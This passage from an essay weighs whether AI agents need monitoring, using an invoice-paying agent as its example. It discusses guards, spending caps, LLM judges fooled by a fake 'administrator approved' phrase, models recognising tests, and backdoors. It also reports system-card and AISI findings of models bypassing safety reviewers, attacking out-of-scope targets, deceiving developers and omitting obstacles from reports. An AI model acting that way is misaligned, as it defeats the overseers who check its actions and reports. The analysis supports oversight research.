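This guard stores one bit, whether the agent has read a file. It doesn't take into account the contents of the file or of the last email, so it halts the agent even though the email would only have asked an innocent question. Schneider's mechanisms halt the program. He notes that they could instead refuse a step and let the program try another, but this would not enlarge the set of rules they can enforce.

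The guard works only if the agent cannot alter the guard's record of the state and the guard recognises every way of reading and sending. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it. When the agent pays the €300 invoice, it could write somebody's salary in the reference line, and the guard would detect only a payment.

*Tether* (2026) gives a modern version of the problem. Its example rule forbids an AI agent from uploading a file that it copied from a listed server and has not rewritten since. Designers can define this rule in terms of separate tools for writing and copying files. If the agent instead works through a general command line, the guard receives only strings of text and can apply the rule only approximately.

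Researchers now build guards of this kind for agents based on large language models (LLMs). *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call, and the order of the calls, against formal rules and can detect a breach before the call takes effect. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a similar guard for "skills", the written instructions agents use to perform a task, and treats Schneider's results as the theoretical limit on what the guard can enforce.

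### What a guard can and cannot enforce

That limit arises because a guard has information about only one run of the program, up to the present step. It can therefore enforce only rules that can be checked one run at a time. It can't allow a breach on the chance that later steps will correct it, because the run might end first. It must also be able to reject any forbidden run after a finite number of steps.

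Rules that meet these requirements are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. If P is the set of permitted runs, σ is a run, σ[..i] is its first i steps and τ is any continuation, then P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every τ.

Schneider proves that execution monitoring can enforce a rule only if every run that breaks the rule reaches a point after which no step can make the run comply.

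Access control qualifies because a run violates the policy as soon as the program attempts an operation it has no right to perform. For example, if the policy bars an agent from paying strangers, a single such payment violates it, whatever the agent does next.

A guard cannot check rules about information flow, because it sees only the run that happened. Suppose the invoice agent reads which supplier will lose its contract, then pays that supplier a day late. Whether the delay reveals the secret depends on what the agent would have done if the file had named another supplier. In practice, designers enforce a stricter rule that guards can check, such as a ban on sending messages after reading the file, and accept that it also blocks harmless messages.

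Availability is a safety property only in some forms. The rule "every supplier eventually gets paid" can never be definitively broken, because the agent could always pay tomorrow. Adding a 30-day limit makes it a safety property, because once an invoice has gone unpaid for 31 days, the violation can't be undone. A guard can enforce only safety properties, but it can't enforce all of them. Schneider points out that a guard can halt a program but not time, so it can't keep the deadline from passing.

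Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this remark into a general condition. They divide actions into those that a guard can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A guard can enforce a rule only if every breach requires an action that the guard can prevent. One example rule forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure. The guard can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse the login, so the rule is enforceable. Another requires a delivery within three units of time after a request. The guard can't enforce this rule, because the breach occurs when the clock ticks past the limit without a delivery, and the guard can't prevent the tick.

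The same division applies in the accounts department. Fraudsters sometimes pose as a supplier and announce new bank details. The payment software can enforce a rule against paying any supplier for three days after its details change, because it controls the payment, though not the change. It can't enforce a rule requiring the agent to pay every genuine invoice within 30 days.

A guard with more powers can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only accept an action or halt the program. A monitor that can also suppress actions and insert its own can enforce every reasonable safety property and some other rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents, using the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every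 payment. A monitor could enforce this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. A guard that must allow or refuse each payment at once cannot enforce it, because allowed payments can't be recalled. Ray proves that such guards can enforce only safety properties, even if they can replace a forbidden action with a permitted one.

### Observation that informs nobody

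The critic is right that a guard observes, but it doesn't tell anyone what it observes. If the agent attempted a €600 payment a thousand times in one night, the guard would block every attempt, and the accounts department might never know. The guard can therefore replace a person who would simply block the payment, but not one who would wonder why the agent kept trying. An alarm after the tenth refusal would make the guard a monitor in the ordinary sense.

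An AI system doesn't need to be monitored for actions it has no means of taking. If an agent has no email tool, there are no emails to inspect, and nobody has to define which ones are dangerous. But some channels that seem to be missing are actually blocked by a guard. For example, an agent without the password to a payroll account is kept out only because the bank's login page checks for it. A computer with no network hardware stays offline without any such check.

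So the objection holds for guards only if "without monitoring" means that not even software observes anything. It does not hold for missing capabilities, and it matters little to a company that only wants to know whether its staff can stop watching.

### Limits on the rate and on the total

A fixed limit may still depend on someone eventually checking the system. The invoice agent can spend at most €200,000 per day, which limits how fast the company can lose money but not how much it can lose in total. If the agent goes wrong and every payment it makes is worthless to the company, the loss after n days without a check can reach €200,000 × n, which is €6 million after 30 days.

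The company could instead give the agent a prepaid account of €200,000 that does not refill automatically. The agent can then lose at most €200,000, no matter how long it goes unmonitored.

| Time without a check | Most the agent can lose under the daily cap | Most it can lose from the prepaid account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| 7 days | €1.4 million | €200,000 |
| 30 days | €6 million | €200,000 |

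The agent normally spends about €150,000 a day, so the prepaid account would run out on the second day and need more than 20 refills a month. If somebody reviews the payments before each refill, the company is auditing the agent, and if nobody does, the total is unlimited again. But if people forget about the agent, a prepaid account makes it stop when the account is empty, and the suppliers complain, whereas a daily cap lets it go on spending.

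A daily cap of €200,000 can still suit a company that checks at intervals. If the company can bear to lose at most €1 million, and each check would reliably reveal the problem, it has to check at least every five days. The cap also requires a clock that the agent cannot change. Otherwise, the agent could start a new day at will and get another €200,000 each time. Ray makes the same assumption about a similar rule, a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient.

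These calculations work because money is divisible and the harm grows with each payment. But a single email could leak the company's customer list, so a limit of one email a day would not protect against it. For harms of that kind, a fixed limit has to block the channel altogether.

### Rules about meaning

The company's most important rule is that the agent should pay only genuine invoices. No guard can check this the way it checks an amount, because whether an invoice is genuine depends on what happened in a warehouse and what the sender intended. Ray distinguishes rules that a program can check exactly, such as a daily transfer limit, from rules that require a judgement about content, such as "never email personal information to outsiders". To enforce a rule about content, a guard needs a judge, usually another AI model, and the judge makes mistakes.

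Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 instructions, of which 35 were attempts to hijack an agent. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. AUC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless instruction, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When Ray set the thresholds to certify that the judges would miss at most 5% of attacks, every judge blocked everything. This is probably largely because Ray had too few attacks for the statistical method to certify so low a rate.

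In another test, Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the share of attacks missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. A €500 cap doesn't have this weakness, because a request for €600 exceeds it however the request is worded.

Ray also ran a small agent through 949 tasks in which an attacker tried to hijack it. Attacks succeeded 45 times without a guard and 4 times with one, a judge model that blocked 78% of the agent's calls. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guard, but 5 succeeded only with it. The guard was clearly useful on balance, and larger models may make better judges than the small ones in these runs. But a company could not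 rely on such a guard as it relies on a cap, because it would need to observe the agent and the guard together to learn how often they fail.

### Proof before use

Schneider's other route is to analyse the program before it runs. If someone could prove that the agent never pays a false invoice, the company would need neither the guard nor the judge. This is hard to prove because an AI agent's behaviour comes mostly from a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

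Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, and an annual competition measures their progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical problem. The verifier receives an image classifier, one image and a small number ε, and has to prove that no change to the image smaller than ε would alter the classification, or find one that would. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Eleven teams entered in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

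Part of the difficulty is the amount of computation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that checking this kind of robustness is NP-complete for a common type of network. A verifier that always reaches an answer may therefore need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and faster verifiers sometimes fail to reach one. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so the organisers had to revise their rules in 2026 for counterexamples that fall very close to the line.

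The deeper obstacle is that nobody can write "genuine invoice" as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs, and faster computers would not change that. An image classifier's robustness is suited to proof because it concerns numbers that the verifier already has.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a more abstract reason for pessimism by proving that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviour above a certain complexity. The company needs to certify only the payments it makes, not every acceptable payment, so this limit matters less to it than it may seem. The paper also suggests attaching a separate proof to each decision, as proof-carrying code does for each program.

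*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys methods for agents and finds that each has limitations. Run-time guards are the most practical, but their guarantees cover only one step or a few. Model checking, which explores a system's possible states in advance, can handle richer rules, but realistic tasks have too many states. Verification by language models is easier but lacks formal soundness, so a verdict of "safe" may be wrong.

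### Formal guarantees in 2026

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) study agent frameworks, the programs that turn a model's output into actions. They prove that the framework lets through only actions that comply with a stated policy, whatever the model produces. They compare this with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails. A program called Dafny checked the proof for PocketFlow, a very small framework. Because the proof assumes nothing about the model's aims or abilities, it would still hold for a more capable model.

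The proof assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the framework. Faults in the operating system or the hardware could let an agent bypass it, and Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for almost a decade. They therefore recommend adding a sandbox. Their method also doesn't cover rules about content, such as a ban on deception. In Schneider's terms, they have used analysis to show that a guard works, but the guard still has to check each action. For the invoice agent, such a proof could rule out a programming error in the €500 cap, but it would not detect a false bill for €300.

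The most ambitious attempt to replace oversight with proof, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed course since ARIA set out its plan in early 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Manheim and Homewood cite this line of research as a possible way to avoid writing special limits for each application.

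ARIA then cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop the general method for AI systems. It quickly decided to stop choosing a team for that work, according to an interview it published (ARIA, 2025). Ammann (2026) writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA made the change because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million intended for the cancelled work to tools that help AI agents produce formally verified software and models, with cybersecurity as the first application. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

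This change is weak evidence against guarantees as such, since it reflects a judgement about time and politics. Ammann can point to an earlier American programme for conventional software, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carried a crew. But the revised plan keeps run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence. The monitor would check whether observations still fit the mathematical model of the environment, because a proof based on that model protects people only while the model resembles the world.

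A more modest use of proof may suit the invoice agent better. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues describe research on turning part of what an AI system has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. They compare the system to a physicist, who can write a program to steer a rocket but could not write down how she recognises her mother. The company's agent might produce a program that compares order numbers, quantities and prices, and engineers could prove that it never approves a bill that doesn't match the delivery note. The company could then use that program for routine invoices, without an AI model. It would still need the agent, or a person, to decide whether the delivery note was honest.

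## The case that a trustworthy system need not be watched

A fixed limit can't determine whether a delivery note is honest. Companies have long left such decisions to employees they trust, without watching them all day. Some people would treat AI systems the same way. They can accept that an agent needs information to pay the right bills, since the agent can gather it itself. But they deny that anyone must also check the agent once the company has good enough reason to think it is competent and its aims are sound.

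### Trust as doing without checks

Philosophers often connect trust with not checking. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, collect several versions of this idea. For Annette Baier, trusting people involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits" and leaving them to get on with their work. Keren goes further and holds that reasons to trust someone are also reasons not to monitor them, so a person who trusts may, and sometimes should, ignore some evidence about the other's trustworthiness. In 2010, Taddeo applied the connection to artificial agents, in a model where a program uses fewer resources to check another program the more it trusts that program.

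Keren's version is easiest to accept between people. A friend may be hurt to learn that someone has been reading her messages, even if they reveal nothing. A company that checks its invoice agent's payments insults nobody, and its reasons for not checking are mostly practical, such as the cost of staff. The company has to weigh practical reasons against the risk, whereas Keren's reasons are supposed to exclude monitoring from consideration.

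Loi and colleagues develop the idea into a theory that allows for degrees. In their account, X relies on Y for a goal if they share the goal, X believes that the chance of reaching it is above zero and depends partly on what Y is like, and the reliance is limited to that goal and to a certain period. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular habits, but they did not rely on him in this sense, because he had no intention of helping them tell the time.

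Their definition of monitoring, taken from Castelfranchi and Falcone, includes both detecting and dealing with deviations, so it covers monitoring and intervention as defined earlier. It counts only the money or time X plans to spend after deciding to rely on Y, so looking into Y's reputation beforehand is not monitoring. A company could therefore test its agent for months, stop checking it on the day it goes live, and count as trusting it fully.

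### A degree of trust in numbers

Three things determine the degree of trust: what X stands to gain or lose, how likely X thinks success is, and how much X plans to spend on monitoring. If G is the gain from success, L the loss from failure and p the probability of success, then the "stakes" are

S = pG − (1 − p)L.

Most people would call this the expected result. Because monitoring can make success more likely, p depends on the planned spending m, and so does S. Loi and colleagues consider trust only where S is positive. They then require that more monitoring means less trust if Y seems equally reliable, and that higher stakes mean more trust if the monitoring stays the same. One formula that meets both requirements is

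t = 1 / (1 + I), where I = ∫₀ᵐ dx / S(x).

With no monitoring, I is zero and t is 1, which means full trust. Each dollar spent on monitoring lowers t, and the drop is larger when the expected result is small.

In their example, Claire, a chief executive, hands an innovation project to her staff. Success would bring in $150,000 and failure would cost $100,000. She thinks the staff would have a 60% chance of succeeding unsupervised, and that every $2,500 spent on supervision would add one percentage point. She plans to spend $65,000, which raises her estimate to 86% and the expected result to 0.86 × $150,000 − 0.14 × $100,000 = $115,000. Here S(x) is $50,000 + x, so I is the natural logarithm of 115,000/50,000, about 0.83, and her degree of trust is 1/1.83, or 0.55. The first and last rows below apply the same formulas to other levels of spending.

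| Planned monitoring | Confidence of success | Expected result | Expected result less monitoring cost | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
| $65,000 | 86% | $115,000 | $50,000 | 0.55 |
| $100,000 | 100% | $150,000 | $50,000 | 0.48 |

The fourth column stays the same because, in this simple version, each dollar Claire spends on supervision brings her exactly a dollar of expected gain. Her trust falls by half as she spends more, but on average she ends up no richer or poorer. Her degree of trust therefore can't help her decide how much to supervise.

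### Describing trust and justifying it

"To trust is not to monitor" is a claim about what trust is, and it doesn't follow that a system need not be monitored. Under Loi and colleagues' formula, a manager who thought the project had a 41% chance of success and never checked on it would have a positive expected result, $2,500, and so a degree of trust of 1, higher than Claire's. The formula uses only the trusting person's own estimates, and a careless estimate counts as much as a careful one.

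Loi and colleagues allow that someone may trust a person highly without thinking that person very trustworthy, for instance because close supervision isn't feasible. They also describe a worker who forgets or ignores all corrections. The boss gives this worker simple tasks without supervision, but would supervise more if the worker were conscientious enough to benefit from it. So a lack of monitoring can be a sign that supervision would be wasted.

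Their definition of reliance also requires a shared goal. A company with an AI agent would need to establish that the agent shares its goal, and people worry precisely that it may not. If the agent only behaves as though it does, the company is in the position of Kant's neighbours but doesn't know it.

The formula for the stakes is more useful in practice because it shows how confident someone must be before unmonitored reliance is worthwhile. The expected result is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). For Claire, the threshold is 40%. If failure would instead cost $1 billion, the scale of harm that Clymer and colleagues have in mind, she would need a probability of failure below about 1 in 6,700. Fixed limits can therefore help a case for trust. A prepaid account caps L, so a company can reasonably leave an agent unmonitored with €200,000 on much weaker evidence than it would need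 to leave it unmonitored with everything.

### Control through reasons

According to another theory, people might keep control of a system even when they stop watching it. The theory comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments asked for "meaningful human control". Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, explains that this is meant to be the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what happened.

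In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) add that this human must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

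They illustrate tracking with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but does not respond to humidity, so it tracks temperature alone. An invoice agent would track the company's reasons if it stopped paying a supplier when the company had good reason to stop, and kept paying when only the supplier's logo had changed.

A thermometer in an empty room still tracks the temperature. Tracking depends on how a system would respond if the reasons were different, not on whether anyone is watching. On this theory, a system can be under human control while no human observes it. Chin and colleagues would deny this unless somebody kept a working control loop. The sleeping driver from Frankfurt's hill would have no control over an ordinary car, but might still control one that responded to the driver's reasons.

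The reasons still have to reach the system. If the company decides to stop using a supplier because it learns that the supplier uses forced labour, the agent will go on paying the supplier until somebody tells it to stop or it finds out for itself. Telling the agent requires communication, not monitoring. It is harder to know whether the agent tracks the right reasons. People rely on an unwatched thermometer because they understand how mercury expands and have compared many thermometers. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that AI systems can develop new behaviour as they learn, so a designer's understanding may go out of date. They also warn that when such systems run with little supervision, people may notice harm only in hindsight.

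Leaving a system unmonitored also changes who can fairly be held responsible for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a person's responsibility to match their ability and authority to control the system. If a company switched off its payment reports, it could hardly blame a clerk for a false bill the clerk couldn't see. It would be fairer to blame whoever decided that nobody needed to check.

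### Reliance in place of trust

Taddeo, whose 2010 model tied trust to low monitoring, later argued with McCutcheon and Floridi that organisations should rely on AI for cybersecurity but not trust it. *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019) defines trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done. Relying on a system, in their usage, means keeping some control over the task, above all the power to end it. Loi and colleagues, by contrast, treat trust as one kind of reliance.

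Their argument is normative. They treat trustworthiness as a prediction that the other party will behave as expected, together with a measure of the risk if it doesn't. When the probability of expected behaviour is too low, or nobody can assess it, trust is unjustified. They argue that nobody can assess it for AI in cybersecurity, because the systems are opaque and they learn. Attackers may also have tampered with a system so that it behaves normally until it receives a particular signal, in which case a long record of good behaviour is no evidence that the system is sound. There are too many possible disturbances to test for all of them in practice.

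Taddeo and colleagues recommend that suppliers develop such systems in house and train them against simulated attacks. They also want the systems monitored around the clock during use. The provider would keep a second copy in controlled conditions and raise an alert whenever the deployed one behaved differently. This suits a system with a hidden fault triggered by an outside signal, because the protected copy would not receive the signal. It would suit an AI agent less well, because two copies of a language model can answer the same question differently even when neither is faulty, so the provider would have to tolerate some differences before raising an alert. Taddeo and colleagues accept that the full set of measures may be too expensive for ordinary businesses and insist on it only for national security and defence.

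Someone who favours trust can reply that monitoring also depends on it. *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2002) argues that control requires new forms of trust, such as trust in the controller or in the control itself. A company that checks its agent with a second program trusts the second program. But trusting that program can be less risky than trusting the agent. An engineer can read a short program that compares order numbers with delivery notes from start to finish, which nobody can do with the agent.

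Taddeo and colleagues' argument therefore depends on whether anyone can assess how an AI system will behave. They wrote before agents based on large language models existed, and developers now test these agents far more extensively than earlier systems. If those tests could establish how an agent behaves when nobody is watching, the main objection to trusting it would be much weaker.

### Good behaviour in a test

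A trustworthiness argument, in Clymer and colleagues' sense, has to show that a system reliably will not cause harm even though it could. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and every test is observed. To apply the results to unobserved use, the developer has to assume that the system behaves the same way when it is not observed. That assumption is safe for a bridge, which cannot detect an inspection, but a language model may pick up on signs that a situation is artificial.

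A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the company thinks its agent is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. An honest agent refuses every forged bill. A dishonest one pays one in five, but only when it believes the situation is real. The company sends 20 forged bills as a test, and the agent refuses them all.

If a crooked agent could not recognise tests, the chance that it would refuse all 20 forged bills would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The company could then be about 99% sure that its agent was honest. If a crooked agent recognised nine tests in ten, it would pay the forged bill in only 2% of tests, and the chance that it would refuse all 20 would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The company could then be only 60% sure. If a crooked agent recognised every test, no number of refusals would make the company more confident that its agent was honest.

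More tests help only in the middle case. The company would need about 220 refusals there to get as much evidence as 20 gave at first, and that assumes the agent's failures to recognise tests are random. If it always recognises one style of test, the company learns nothing by repeating that style.

The calculation is the same even if the agent is not plotting against its owner. Training rewards a model for behaving well in situations that resemble training, and the model may have learned that some situations call for more care than others. The calculation also applies to monitoring during use. If an agent can tell that a reviewer is checking its payments, a clean record during the review is weak evidence of how it will behave after the reviewer leaves.

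### Staying within scope

The best current evidence on whether training can keep an agent within its authority concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several tests of whether a model respects limits it could try to bypass. OpenAI switched off its system-level safeguards for these tests, so the results reflect the models' own behavior.

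| What the model did wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted targets outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Made unauthorised transactions, without a confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Made unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

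The first three rows come from runs at maximum reasoning effort. In the third, the models faced cybersecurity puzzles chosen for their extreme difficulty, and the surrounding test equipment was an easier target but off limits. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned puzzle honestly 1.3% of the time. The last two rows come from simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and a confirmation policy that defines when the model should stop and ask the user. All the tests are deliberately hard, so the rates are weak evidence of how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

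OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, and says it did not design training exercises to target the third. This is evidence that good behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations. However, some unauthorised transactions still occurred, which would matter to the owner of an invoice agent.

OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the earlier model. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour. Because these tasks resemble real work, they are probably harder to recognise as a test. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and it found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to Astra disclosing less in its reasoning.

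OpenAI itself warns that a zero in one of these tests does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, went further in a passage quoted by the publication Transformer. It observed higher rates of evaluation awareness in Astra, meaning signs that the model recognises a test, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

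### A different test, a different ranking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested Astra before its release, with less reassuring results. It gave each model a simulated security exercise and recorded whether the model attacked software outside the exercise's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

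AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and no live system was at risk. AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the exercise to a list of local components, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

So Astra was the better behaved model in OpenAI's tests but the worse behaved one in AISI's. Ability may explain part of the difference, since a weaker model may have scored lower because it tried to complete an attack and failed. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the other two models, including using fake identities to deceive developers. The more likely explanation is that respect for limits depends heavily on the situation. This weakens the argument from trustworthiness, which has to cover situations nobody has tested.

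Test recognition complicates this result too. AISI names it as the main limitation of its work, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. A model might attack a target because it thinks the target isn't real, just as it might behave well because it thinks it is being graded. Test recognition therefore weakens evidence of bad behavior as well as good. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

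Good intentions towards the world don't make an agent safer if it mistakes the world for a test. An earlier incident may be an example. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes AISI's report on cybersecurity tests it ran from 25 to 28 July 2026. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It could not tell how far the model understood that the people were real.

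### Trust from one version to the next

Even if a company were satisfied that one model could be trusted without monitoring, it would have to ask the question again about the next. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The reports give no rates, so outsiders cannot judge from them how much worse the model behaved.

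For example, an agent in an accounts department that gives up when a supplier's details don't match is safe but annoying. If its developers train it to persist, it may clear more invoices, but it may also start correcting the details itself.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes how OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Similar scores from a model that recognises more tests are weaker evidence than the earlier scores were. Earlier versions had not improved steadily either, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to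 go beyond what the user intended.

These results show that testing can catch a decline before release, and the developer of GPT-6.1 Astra acted on such a finding by shelving the model. The results give much less support to leaving a capable agent unmonitored after release. Some of the caution that developers train into these models depends on a person being there who can refuse. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

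OpenAI describes alignment as its main way of preventing misbehaviour by Astra, but it also monitors all of the model's tool use outside the company for signs of misalignment. It says this monitoring takes a significant amount of computing power.

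## The case that monitoring cannot be counted on either

Monitoring on the scale of OpenAI's is worth the expense only if it catches misbehaviour that training has failed to prevent. Some writers doubt that it can be relied on to do this, because nobody can fully foresee what AI systems will be able to do and because the people watching them miss a great deal. If these writers are right, a company cannot make a dangerous agent safe by adding a monitor, and has to either restrict the agent further or not use it.

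### Yampolskiy's argument, premise by premise

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can monitor advanced AI well enough to foresee all of its capabilities. By monitorability he means the ability to predict accurately which advanced capabilities a system may show, early enough to intervene. If I is the set of possible inputs and U the set of advanced capabilities, a monitor is a function

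M: I → P(U),

where P(U) is the set of all subsets of U. For every input, the monitor has to name the right combination of capabilities. With only ten capabilities there are already 1,024 combinations. This asks far more of a monitor than gathering information about a system in use.

Yampolskiy gives more than a dozen reasons why no monitor can meet this standard, and they vary in strength.

*Capabilities appear without warning.* Yampolskiy writes that GPT-4 could program and play chess without explicit training in either. People may learn of an ability only when someone happens to give the system an input that reveals it. Critics reply that smaller models already had the beginnings of such abilities, so a careful observer could have predicted them. Yampolskiy answers that this helps only with abilities someone thought to test. The premise that capabilities appear without warning is probably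 his best, because it assumes neither deception nor superhuman intelligence.

An AI system that keeps learning after release can acquire skills it lacked during training, so earlier tests go out of date.

*Systems may behave differently under observation.* Yampolskiy borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. He also cites Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only when somebody was monitoring them. The signs that Astra recognises tests make different behaviour under observation more plausible than it was in 2024, although recognising a test does not mean it is planning a betrayal.

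*Inspection can miss deliberate tampering.* Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier, so that a slight change to any input alters the output. Even someone with full access to the classifier's code cannot efficiently tell it from one without a backdoor. The proof concerns models from a trainer the user has reason to distrust.

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to run it step by step. If advanced AI is like this, a simplified model of it will sometimes predict its behavior wrongly.

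*People are too slow and too few to monitor AI systems.* Machines act faster than people can react, they may come to do things people cannot understand, and Yampolskiy imagines trillions of them running at once.

Other premises add little to the case. Yampolskiy compares monitoring to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and says that a system must stop learning before anyone can assess its state. But a developer can copy the system and study the copy, and Yampolskiy quotes a proposal to re-examine an AI's past states with better tools. He also notes that nobody can directly observe a machine's conscious experience, if it has any. That matters for the machine's welfare, but an accounts department can find a false payment without knowing what the agent experienced.

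### No complete monitor, or no useful one

Yampolskiy's definition requires accurate predictions for every input, so a monitor fails it by making one wrong prediction. His premises support the claim that every monitor will miss some capability. It doesn't follow that any monitor will miss most capabilities, or that the ones it misses will be dangerous. Yampolskiy seems to accept this, since he calls continuous monitoring after release "crucial" and recommends partial remedies such as complete logs and AI systems that check one another.

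Many useful monitors check what a system does without predicting it. A clerk who compares payments with delivery notes will notice that goods never came, even without foreseeing that the invoice agent might learn to forge a signature. Irreducibility doesn't prevent this check, because the clerk follows the agent's payments as they happen. The bank statement will also show a false payment triggered by a backdoor, even if the backdoor itself can't be found in the model.

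The cases a monitor misses matter most when the harm is permanent. If a monitor catches nine in ten false bills, the company loses a tenth of what it would otherwise have lost, which may be acceptable. If the same monitor guarded against an irreversible disaster and the system made ten independent attempts, the chance of catching them all would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone to prevent such disasters, but a poor reason to stop monitoring for false bills.

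He adds that someone who observes a problem may be unable to correct it, because developers don't know how to make the necessary changes inside a large model. This limits intervention rather than monitoring.

### Half an hour of attention

Psychologists doubted human monitors long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in industrial plants and on flight decks, whose work had shifted from controlling a process to watching a machine control it. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, she reported that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot do the basic job of watching for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes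 make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an alert operator would struggle to monitor the computer, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The company installed it because it makes decisions faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, there is little reason to prefer the operator's judgement when the two disagree.

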